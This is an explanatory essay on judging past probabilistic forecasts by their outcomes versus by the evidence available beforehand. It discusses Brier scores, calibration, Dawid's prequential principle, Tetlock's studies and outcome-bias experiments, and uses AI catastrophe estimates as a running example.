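# Judging whether an event happened versus judging what probability was justified beforehand

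## Two questions that can be asked about a past forecast

A probabilistic forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a bank fails this year. Such forecasts are routine in weather prediction, flood control, finance and epidemiology, as Waghmare and Ziegel note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Once the date has passed, a critic can ask whether the event happened, or what probability the evidence supported on the day of the forecast. The two questions tend to lead to similar verdicts over a long run of cases, but the verdicts can differ for a single event, especially a rare and grave one such as a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI).

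Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, 10 of them red, and anyone may count them. Before a blind draw, Anna gives red a 10% chance and Ben gives it 60%. The ball is red. Ben did better judged by the outcome, because he gave red a higher probability, but Anna did better judged by the evidence, because the count supported 10%. Drawing a red ball does not change that count. If they kept drawing and put the ball back each time, red would come up about once in ten draws, and Ben would probably lose money if he kept betting on red at his own odds.

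That dispute is easy to settle, since a doubter can empty the urn and count the balls. There is no such way to check a forecaster who gives a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2040. If 5% is the right figure, there are 19 chances in 20 that 2040 will end without a catastrophe. That outcome is even more likely if the right figure is 0.1%, and it would be no great surprise if the right figure is 40%.

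Real estimates run from well under 1% to 50% or so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that defined a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe from AI by 2050 at 5% if AI progresses rapidly and 1% if it progresses slowly. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 1% and 0.08%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The same paper reports that the audience of a talk at Harvard, asked a similar question before the talk began, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. That audience had chosen to come, and the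 wording and date of the question also differed, so the gap is not all disagreement about the same evidence. But no count would settle whatever disagreement remains.

Judging the outcome means scoring a forecast only on whether the event happened. Judging the evidence means asking judges afterwards to estimate the justified probability, which is the probability that someone reasoning well would have reached from the evidence available when the forecaster spoke. The judges' answer, called a ruling, is either one figure or a range, and it can be wrong about the justified probability.

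A forecast scored on a panel's answer can still be a forecast judged on its outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts on whether, before 2100, more than half of the institute's panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Those panelists will be deciding whether it exists, not how likely it looked in 2026.

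The meteorologist Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) distinguishes three kinds of goodness: how well forecasts match what the forecaster really thinks, how well they match what happened, and how much they benefit people who act on them. Judging a forecast by its outcome uses the second criterion. None of the three covers how well the forecast matched the evidence available beforehand.

### Good judgment, bad result

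Writers on decision-making have long classified judgments by both their quality and the quality of their results. Mauboussin's investing book *More Than You Know* reproduces a two-by-two table of this kind from the decision researchers Jay Russo and Paul Schoemaker. The table's labels apply to the urn as follows.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good judgment | Deserved success: says 10%, ball is not red (90 draws in 100) | Bad break: says 10%, ball is red (10 in 100) |
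| Poor judgment | Dumb luck: says 60%, ball is red (10 in 100) | Poetic justice: says 60%, ball is not red (90 in 100) |

A "good result" here means good for the forecaster's record, whether or not it is good for anyone else. Someone who gave a disaster a 60% chance gets a good result if the disaster happens.

Mauboussin's example of dumb luck is a Las Vegas blackjack player who holds seventeen and asks for another card. Nine of the thirteen ranks would put the hand over twenty-one and lose it. The dealer says "Nice hit" after turning over a four, which brings the hand to twenty-one.

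The statistician Mark Otto goes through the same four combinations in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column in the American Statistical Association's magazine, Amstat News. He observes that people instinctively read the table down its columns, by result, while a decision analyst reads it along its rows. Reading along the rows can be hard, as one of Otto's cases shows. A model for setting duck-hunting rules prescribed a liberal season in a dry year, when duck counts were low. The technical team followed the model, partly to keep regulators and hunters committed to the system, and later learned that none of the regulatory teams had used its full season. Otto cannot say whether the technical team decided well or was lucky that the regulatory teams held back.

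If the event had not happened by 2040, the 5% forecast would go in the "good result" column, as would every other forecast below 50%. The outcome would still not settle whether 5% was justified. That would depend on what the evidence had supported, and perhaps also on what people had done in the meantime to lower the risk.

### Three meanings of "the real probability"

Arguments about past forecasts often appeal to "the real probability" of the event, a phrase with at least three meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three related concepts. The first is a physical concept, which applies to systems in the world whatever anyone thinks (a radium atom will probably decay within 10,000 years). The second is the support that a body of evidence gives to a claim, and the third is a person's degree of confidence. The degree of confidence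 is the forecast itself, and judging it requires the other two concepts. The evidential support must be tied to a date, because evidence accumulates.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows why the date of a forecast matters. A telescope in Chile first detected it on 27 December 2024, and astronomers soon saw that it might strike the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records how the estimated probability of impact changed as observations came in. On 18 February 2025 it was 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. A day later it was 1.5%. It fell to 0.28% after the next night's observations and to 0.004% within days.

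Three different things might claim to be the real probability of an impact:

- The physical chance. The asteroid was on one particular orbit all along. Over so short a span gravity leaves little to luck, so the physical chance was presumably close to zero even on the day of the 3.1% figure.
- The probability that the evidence supported at the time. On 18 February the observations fitted a range of orbits, and about 3% of that range led to the Earth.
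- The risk as understood later. After a few more nights of observation it was 0.004%.

The fall from 3.1% to 0.004% does not show that NASA made a mistake. The European Space Agency's (ESA's) *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that this rise and fall is a familiar pattern. As observations narrow the range of possible orbits, the Earth at first takes up a growing share of that range. In most cases, the range then shrinks away from the Earth and the probability drops to nearly zero. The same thing happened with the Moon. When the asteroid faded from view in 2025, it had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. New images from the Webb space telescope later ruled this out, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

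Judging the evidence means working out what probability it supported at the time of the forecast. That probability is different from the physical chance of the event. Nobody knows how to measure the physical chance of an AI catastrophe, and it may not even exist as a definite number, because so much depends on choices that people have yet to make. The probability the evidence supported is also different from the risk as understood later. People who know the outcome may confuse what they know now with what a forecaster should have known then, an error that psychologists call hindsight bias.

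### The Brier score

Judging the outcome needs a rule that turns a forecast and a result into a number. The most popular one comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", that is, into choosing the forecast that would score well over the one they believed. Brier's answer was to square the gap between forecast and outcome. Write q for the forecast probability, and let X be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

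Brier score = (q − X)²

Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. (Brier's original score runs from 0 to 2 because he added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain". Some authors reverse the sign so that higher is better.) When the ball is red, Anna scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

Two lines of algebra show why the rule gives no reason to hedge. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability p, and reports q. With probability p the score will be (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it will be q². The forecaster therefore expects a score of

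p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The report q does not affect p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster expects the best score by reporting exactly what they believe. A scoring rule with this feature is proper. Waghmare and Ziegel call it strictly proper when, as here, every other report has a worse expected score.

Plausible alternatives fail this test. If the score were the absolute difference between q and X, without the square, a person who believed 10% would expect a score of 0.1 + 0.8q. This is lowest when q is 0, so forecasters would improve their expected score by exaggerating and reporting 0%.

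The same algebra describes the long run if p stands for the share of red balls in the urn. Over many draws Anna averages 0.09 and Ben 0.34, so the Brier score does favour the better judge in the end. The trouble lies in the single draw. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, splits the score for one event into three parts, which with lower scores counted as better are

(q − X)² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + (p − X)(2q − 1)

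The first part is the same for everybody, the middle part is the penalty for a wrong probability, and the last part is luck, which averages out to zero. For the red ball, Anna's 0.81 is 0.09 plus no penalty plus 0.72 for bad luck. Ben's 0.16 is 0.09 plus a penalty of 0.25 minus 0.18 for good luck. The difference in luck favored Ben by 0.90, far more than his penalty of 0.25.

This accounting is possible because p is known for the urn. Outside such examples, MacKay says, the true probability "is not and never can be known". For the AI forecast, only the total score can be calculated. If 2040 passes without the catastrophe, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, the 5% forecast scores 0.0025 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The lower the forecast, the better the score, whatever the evidence was. If the catastrophe happens, the 5% forecast scores about 0.90. Judging the forecast against the evidence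 would instead mean comparing the 5% with a panel's ruling.

Many forecasts taken together can be checked in another way, without knowing p for any one of them. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) defines a rain forecaster as well calibrated if, for every probability the forecaster states, the proportion of those days on which it rains matches that probability. For example, it should rain after about 70% of the forecasts of 70%. Brier made an early comparison of this kind with 85 rain forecasts. Rain was more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, but it followed only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

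A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as their forecast every day will be well calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Calibration is also a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of an AI catastrophe cannot be well or badly calibrated.

### Where the two sides part

People who judge a forecast by its outcome and people who judge it by the evidence available beforehand can agree about the urn and all of the algebra, but they disagree on four points.

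- Whether a single justified probability exists. The urn supports 10% and nothing else. On the asteroid, NASA's peak figure was 3.1% and ESA's was 2.8%, a difference too small to trouble anyone. Estimates of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of ten or more, and the evidence may not be able to choose among them.
- Whether judges should know the outcome. What happened is some evidence of what was likely, but it can also distort a judge's view of what the forecaster could have known.
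- How much a few outcomes show. One red ball put Ben ahead of Anna. It is a matter of calculation how many draws it takes to reverse that, and how many draws the world supplies on questions about AI.
- Whether people can judge past risks in practice. Even if a justified probability exists, a panel working years later has to reconstruct what was known and agree on what it supported, without a count of the balls to check its answer against.

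## The case for judging only what happened

People who judge a forecast only by its outcome acknowledge that luck affects the result, but they argue that luck evens out over many forecasts and that a public outcome is harder to dispute than an opinion about what somebody should have believed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent decades scoring political experts' forecasts, supplied much of the evidence for this view. The statistician Philip Dawid turned it into a formal principle.

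### Excuses for failed forecasts

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked specialists to put probabilities on political and economic events, most only a few years away. When the outcome was not the one they had thought likely, many did not concede that they had been wrong. Some said that the event had almost happened. Anyone who had expected Canada to break up, for instance, could point to Quebec's 1995 referendum, in which independence lost by about one percentage point. Others said that the event would still happen, only later. Some blamed an outside shock, or argued that exaggerating a danger had been the right mistake to make.

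Any of these excuses may be true, but people tend to use them only when their forecasts fail. An expert whose forecast came true by a narrow margin seldom volunteers that it almost failed. Tetlock subtitled a 1998 article on the subject "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". Scoring only the outcome stops forecasters from choosing when to make allowances. If someone gives a 90% chance to an AI catastrophe before 2041 and none occurs, the Brier score is 0.81, even if they now expect the catastrophe in 2045.

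Forecasters can also say, correctly, that unlikely things sometimes happen, but a long record limits how often they can say it. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote Tetlock's figures for ten-year forecasts from 1985 to 2005. Pessimists gave probabilities of 70% to bleak scenarios, of which 12% came true. Optimists gave 65% to rosy ones, of which 15% came true. If 70% had been the right figure, about three in ten of the pessimists' scenarios would have failed to come true, rather than almost nine in ten.

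Beck (2017), introducing an interview with Tetlock, notes that accountability sometimes leads people to conform to the views of those they answer to. Forecasters who expect a panel to score them have a reason to guess what the panel will think, but such guesses can't improve a score based only on what happened.

Judging by outcomes also rewards people who know something the judges do not. Suppose the red balls in an urn are slightly larger than the rest, which makes them easier to find by hand, and only Clara has noticed. One ball in ten is red, but red comes up in 30% of draws, and Clara gives it a 30% chance. A panel that knows only the count would rule that 10% was justified and mark her down. Over many draws, though, her Brier score averages 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 10%. Clara could tell the panel about the balls, but other forecasters may be unable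 to put what they know into words, or the panel may not believe their explanation.

### Dawid's prequential principle

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, called this way of assessing forecasts "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". The forecaster gives a probability for the next event, sees what happens, then gives a probability for the event after that, and so on. At the end, a critic assesses the whole series. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, state the weak prequential principle, which is that the critic's assessment should depend only on the forecasts the forecaster actually gave and the outcomes that followed.

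Suppose two people both forecast a 70% chance of rain on Monday, 20% on Tuesday and 50% on Wednesday. One ran a physical model of the atmosphere and the other read a horoscope. Under the principle, they get the same grade. It also doesn't matter what either would have said about Wednesday if Tuesday had turned out differently.

In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid aims to use past performance as a guide to future performance. For that purpose, the forecaster can be a black box, and the truth or beauty of the underlying theory doesn't matter. Dawid also wants the assessment to stay close to the data, which excludes what might have happened in other circumstances. And because the forecaster commits to a number before seeing the result, the outcome cannot have influenced the forecast.

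Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, adds a philosophical reason. We can observe whether a coin lands heads, but Dawid cannot conceive of any way to measure its propensity to land heads on a particular toss. He therefore treats probabilities as terms in a theory, with no direct counterpart in the physical world, and follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that a theory must face tests it could fail. Such a test has to compare a series of probabilities with a series of outcomes.

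One of these tests adds up the gaps between outcomes and forecasts, then divides by the typical size of that total if the forecasts were right. Write pᵢ for the forecast of event i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

Z = Σ(xᵢ − pᵢ) / √Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If the forecasts were right and the series is long, Z should behave like a draw from the standard bell curve. For example, if someone forecasts a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on 55 of them, Z is −15/4.58, or about −3.3. A forecaster with the right probabilities would land at least that far from zero in about one in a thousand such series. The critic doesn't need to know the true probability of rain or how the forecaster arrived at 70%. Under what Dawid and Vovk call the strong prequential principle, the test's statistical behavior should not depend, at least in the long run, on the details of the process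 behind the forecasts.

Dawid accepts that, under this approach, no outcome can refute a single probability between 0 and 1. For long series, however, the approach yields something close to a justified probability. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, shows that any two sequences of forecasts that pass a sufficiently strict calibration test on the same outcomes must eventually agree. Dawid is willing to call the agreed values objectively correct, but only relative to the information that went into them. A forecaster with satellite images and one with only a calendar could both be right about tomorrow's rain while giving different probabilities. So Dawid, too, ties the right probability to the evidence, but relies on outcomes rather than judges to find it.

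### Holding forecasters to results or to reasoning

Even if outcomes are the right standard, holding people to them might make them forecast worse, as many psychologists expected. In laboratory studies, people who had to answer for results often thought less carefully than people who had to explain their reasoning. But most of those studies lasted a single session and used tasks that involved little luck.

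Researchers ran a longer test in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The researchers held one group accountable only for accuracy, a second only for reasoning, a third equally for both, and a comparison group for neither. Half of the reasoning score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and citing sources, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of each person's written explanations.

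The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale.

| What the group answered for | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Results | 0.28 |
| Results and reasoning | 0.30 |
| Reasoning | 0.33 |
| Neither | 0.41 |

The last row is the least reliable, because the researchers did not assign people to that group at random and gave them no training. They did randomly assign people to be held accountable for either results or reasoning, so the gap between 0.28 and 0.33 is better evidence. The gap was wider on questions that opened later in the season, which suggests that people learned from results. It was much smaller for individual forecasters (0.018), and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured errors without squaring them.

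One benefit of holding forecasters accountable for their reasoning was that their explanations persuaded readers more often. Those explanations led readers to change their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for explanations from forecasters held accountable for results. When readers changed their forecasts, the average gain in accuracy was about the same whichever group had written the explanation.

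This is moderately good evidence that scoring forecasters on results improves their forecasts when results arrive often. In the tournament, forecasters received accuracy scores about three times a month. But *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation Tetlock supervised, reports experiments in which accountability generally did not improve judgment on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

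The experiment is weaker evidence against judging forecasts by a panel's ruling. The raters scored how useful an explanation was, and nobody asked them what probability the evidence had supported. The researchers also compared the groups on accuracy, which the reasoning group was not working toward.

A record of results also helps people who consult forecasters. Atanasov (2020) cites a finding that giving more weight to forecasters with better past performance made a group's combined forecasts more accurate.

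### Waiting 25 years

One objection is that many important questions take decades to settle. Tetlock asked experts some questions of this kind in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year deadlines passed in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues then scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. They spent only roughly a minute on each country. The table gives average Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, on the scale from 0 to 1.

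| 25-year forecasts | Nuclear proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Always forecasting the actual frequency of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Always forecasting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Proliferation specialists beat the other forecasters, and both groups beat a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Border specialists did no better than anyone else. Without the outcomes, it would have been hard to tell which kind of expertise improved forecasts.

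A panel judging what probability was justified might have missed what specialists knew about Pakistan. In 1997, 11 proliferation specialists gave Pakistan an average 58% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within five years, and the other 23 forecasters gave it 38%. One specialist wrote that "India and Pakistan are on the edge of declaring". Both countries tested weapons in 1998. Judged by that outcome, a forecast of 58% scores 0.18 and one of 38% scores 0.38, where lower is better. If the 23 had sat as a panel, they would presumably have ruled that something near 38% was justified and marked the specialists down for a better-informed forecast. A panel of specialists would have avoided that mistake, but somebody would have had to know which specialists to trust.

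Tetlock and colleagues also tested the excuse that an event almost happened. They judged that Iran was the only country whose nuclear status could plausibly have turned out differently, and rescored the forecasts as if it had acquired the bomb. The specialists' lead grew slightly. When the researchers imagined that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had acquired nuclear weapons as well, the lead shrank a little but survived. The border specialists still had no significant lead when the border questions were rescored as if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded. Researchers can therefore take near misses into account without letting each forecaster decide when they count, although somebody still has to judge which near misses were plausible.

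The study is a fair demonstration that waiting can work, within limits acknowledged in the paper. It covered slow-moving subjects, chosen to give forecasters a chance, and only five of the 42 proliferation questions ended in a change.

We learned much less about nuclear war by waiting. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others at 18%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody can tell from one run of history whether the risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war would still have been 28%.

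### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra raise a different problem, which a longer record does not solve. If it rains every second day, someone who always forecasts the long-run frequency, 50%, is perfectly calibrated. Someone who forecasts 90% on the wet days and 10% on the dry days is far more useful but is not calibrated, because it always rains after a 90% forecast and never after a 10% one.

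Such a simple pattern is easy to catch by checking odd and even days separately. But Foster and Vohra prove that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days. The proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. If the opponent had to announce a strategy in advance, including any use of chance, the forecaster could work out the probability of rain each day and stay close to calibrated by reporting it, rounded to one of a fixed set of values. The minimax theorem, a standard result about two-player games, then guarantees that the forecaster has a strategy that does as well without the announcement.

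The strategy has to involve chance because, as Foster and Vohra noted in their earlier *Asymptotic Calibration*, the opponent can always beat a forecaster who doesn't randomize. The opponent can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep the day dry otherwise.

Stricter tests do not remove the problem. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a finite number of forecasts. If such a test nearly always passes people who know the true probabilities, then someone who knows only how the test works also has a strategy that nearly always passes. The strategy may require an impractical amount of computation, but the theorem still gives reason to doubt that outcomes alone can show that a single forecaster is knowledgeable.

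Defenders of judging by outcomes can reply that they need not rely on calibration alone. In the rain example, a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score gives the forecaster who always says 50% a penalty of 0.25 a day, while alternating between 10% and 90% gets only 0.01. Foster and Vohra agree that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters. But they deny that such a score can validate one forecaster alone, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the weather is. An average of 0.25 is poor if rain follows a pattern, but nobody can beat it in the long run if rain is like the toss of a fair coin.

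Betting is another way to compare forecasters. Dawid and Vovk suggest rejecting a forecaster if a gambler who starts with £1, bets at the forecaster's own odds and never risks going into debt could win an unlimited amount. In the urn example, 10 of the 100 balls are red, and Anna gives red a probability of 10% while Ben gives it 60%. Before each draw, Anna bets 90% of her money on "not red" and 10% on "red", matching her own probabilities. At Ben's odds, this multiplies her money by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 when the ball is not red and by 0.1/0.6 = 1/6 when it is. If one of ten draws is red, her £1 becomes about £246. A single draw that came up red would leave her with 17 pence, so the method depends on having enough outcomes.

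Foster and Vohra review a proof by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that a comparison of this kind can identify, within a fixed number of events, which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, assuming that one of them does. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni found that, without this assumption, forecasters can pass a test meant to identify someone who knows the true probabilities even when none of them does. If two people who don't understand AI risks forecast them, a long enough record could show which person did better, but not that that person's probabilities were right.

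## The case for judging what the evidence supported

Many important decisions come up only once, so there is no long record of outcomes to show who makes them well. Decision analysts, who advise companies and governments on such choices, judge a decision by what the decision-maker knew at the time. The case for judging a forecast by the evidence then available applies the same reasoning to probabilities.

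### Good decisions with bad results

The engineer Ronald Howard coined the term "decision analysis" in the 1960s, as Abbas, Horvitz and colleagues recount in *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026). In Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’*, Howard says that no one can rate a decision by the quality of its outcome. He also tells students that only their decisions will change their future lives. People control how carefully they decide, but luck also affects the outcome, so judging people by results partly rewards or punishes them for luck.

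*Defining Decision Quality*, from the Decision Education Foundation, a charity Howard co-founded, gives the example of someone who applies for an appealing job and doesn't get it. That person would apply again if a similar job came up, so applying was no mistake. The foundation does expect better decisions to bring better results on average, as do people who judge by outcomes.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the psychologist Ward Edwards, who called the distinction "a very familiar elementary point". Edwards wrote that a decision is a bet and that judging it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

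Forecasts supply the odds. In a 1968 paper that Howard and Matheson reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), Howard uses a probability to describe what somebody knows about a coin, rather than a physical property of the coin that takes many tosses to measure. To show why this matters, Howard gives the example of a space program that must base its decisions on a single launch of a hundred-million-dollar rocket. Engineers can't repeat the launch a thousand times, but they can still reason about what they know.

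Howard therefore writes every probability together with the information behind it. In modern notation, P(A | E) is the probability of event A given evidence E. For the urn with 10 red balls in 100,

P(red | the count) = 10%
P(red | the count, and a red ball in the hand) = 100%

Both lines are correct, and a forecast made before the draw should be judged by the first. Howard treats a probability as one person's state of knowledge. But to judge what the evidence supported, the judges must also be able to say that one person's number fitted the evidence better than another's.

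### The surgery experiments

Outcome bias is rating the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. Baron and Hershey measured it in five experiments. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read about 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, the students read the same case, except that the man died.

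The students rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking. Across seven matched pairs of cases, they rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it had turned out well. They favored the successful version in 44% of comparisons and the failed version in 9%. In the rest they gave equal ratings, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the bias look smaller than it was.

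In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) removed that problem by showing each of 692 online participants only one version of the heart case. The table gives the average ratings from both studies. The effect size is the gap between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.

| Heart surgery case | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Effect size |
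|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician decided | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient decided | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, physician decided | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient decided | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The effect sizes are not strictly comparable, because the first study compared each student's own ratings and the second compared separate groups. The newer figures are much more precise, but they come from a single scenario. Before rating the decision, participants also had to state correctly whether the operation had succeeded, which may have drawn their attention to the outcome. Since nobody rated the decision without learning the result, the study cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

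People showed the bias even when they thought outcomes should not count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, but all seven showed the bias. Four of the eight believed the outcome had not affected their ratings, and all four were wrong. In the replication, only 44 people said the outcome should not count, and they too gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought it should count, so Edwards's elementary point may be less familiar to the public than to decision analysts. But these people answered that question after rating the decision, so they may have been defending their ratings.

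An outcome can be evidence about the quality of a decision, so the participants' judgments could be defended as sensible. A physician may know things about a patient that an outsider does not, and a death is some evidence that the physician overlooked a warning. Baron and Hershey accept this as a general rule, noting that after a space shuttle accident it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision if one knows nothing else. To control for this, they told participants that the decider had no further information, and in their third experiment they replaced surgery with a roulette wheel.

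In one of those gambles, a man could choose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the $200, the gamble's result affected the rating, which was 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won.

In the last experiment, participants had good reason to prefer a student who lost to one who won. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine another student drawing cards for both of them, with each getting $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" whose mix of colors was unknown. In one version, the other student drew from the mystery deck first, then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, and makes less sense after a red card.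 But when the student had won both draws, 13 participants became more willing to let that student choose for them again and one became less willing. When the student had lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

This is strong evidence that people confuse luck with judgment in single cases, and it counts against both ways of judging a forecast. Scoring a single forecast on its outcome counts luck as judgment. A panel that tried to judge the evidence would be prone to the same confusion, and its task would be harder. Baron and Hershey's participants were given the 8% figure, but a panel would have to estimate the probability, and hindsight bias could distort its estimate.

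### Grading a single forecast

In a 2020 essay, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who used to bet and trade for a living, made an unusually thorough attempt to grade individual forecasts. He distinguished an "easy mode", in which a critic has many independent forecasts and market prices to compare them with, from a "hard mode", in which the critic must judge one forecast of a one-off event.

In hard mode, Mowshowitz first imagines history running again from the day of the forecast and asks how often the same thing would happen. For a sports result, he asks what the odds would be if the teams met again next week. This test can mislead when the outcome was already settled but nobody knew it. The asteroid 2024 YR4 would presumably miss the Earth in every replay, yet 3% was a good forecast in February 2025. Mowshowitz allows for this by asking which facts the forecaster could have checked and which they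 had no way of knowing. A replay meant to judge the evidence has to vary all the facts the forecaster had no way of knowing.

He also breaks forecasts into parts to check that they are consistent. Two probabilities can each look sensible and still imply a third that does not. A forecast can also conflict with how the forecaster would respond to news. Suppose someone gives a candidate a 30% chance, and would go up to 50% after a good debate and down to 20% after a bad one. These numbers are consistent only if the chance of a good debate is one in three, because ⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 20% = 30%. If they expect a good debate, 30% is too low given how they would update.

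Finally, he looks for hidden assumptions, meaning things that the forecast took for granted and that the forecaster might have rejected if asked.

Mowshowitz applies these tests to the 2016 US presidential election. By his account, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a roughly 25% chance just before the vote, and many commentators put it close to zero. The cartoonist Scott Adams had said 98% in May. Trump won, so the Brier scores are 0.0004 for Adams, 0.56 for Silver and 0.98 for anyone who said 1%.

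The forecasters rank differently if we imagine the election being rerun. Trump lost the popular vote and narrowly won the electoral college after many things went his way in the last week. Moving about a hundred thousand votes could have reversed the result. He trailed in the polls, but by a margin within the range of past polling errors. A reasonable forecaster therefore couldn't have made him the favorite or dismissed his chances, and Mowshowitz puts the reasonable range at about 20% to 40%, which includes Silver's forecast. A forecast of 1% is 19 percentage points below that range and Adams's 98% is 58 points above it, so Adams goes from first place to last.

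Silver's forecast was also sound in its details. It gave a 10% chance that Trump would win while losing the popular vote, as he did. Anyone who calls the victory inevitable has to assume something for which there was no evidence, such as that somebody would have stolen the election if Trump had been about to lose.

### Three forecasts for 2019

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published probabilities for about a hundred events in 2019, and Mowshowitz went through many of them. Alexander gave Trump a 90% chance of still being president at the end of the year but only a 70% chance of leading the prediction markets for the Republican nomination. Together, these imply at least a 20% chance that Trump would still be president but not be leading those markets. Mowshowitz thought this was far too high for a president with no credible challenger, and could not defend any figure below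 80% for the nomination.

Two forecasts about Britain conflict in a less obvious way. Alexander gave Theresa May a 70% chance of remaining prime minister and Britain a 60% chance of leaving the European Union. Both figures include the cases in which May stayed and Britain left, so those cases cancel when one figure is subtracted from the other:

P(May stays, Britain doesn't leave) − P(May goes, Britain leaves) = 70% − 60% = 10%

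Alexander gave Brexit a 60% chance and May a 70% chance of staying in office. This implied that May was more likely to stay without delivering Brexit than Britain was to leave under another prime minister. Mowshowitz thought leaving under another prime minister was at least as likely. Both forecasts failed, since May resigned and Britain was still a member of the EU when the year ended, but Mowshowitz considered 60% reasonable for Brexit and only faulted the 70% for May as too high.

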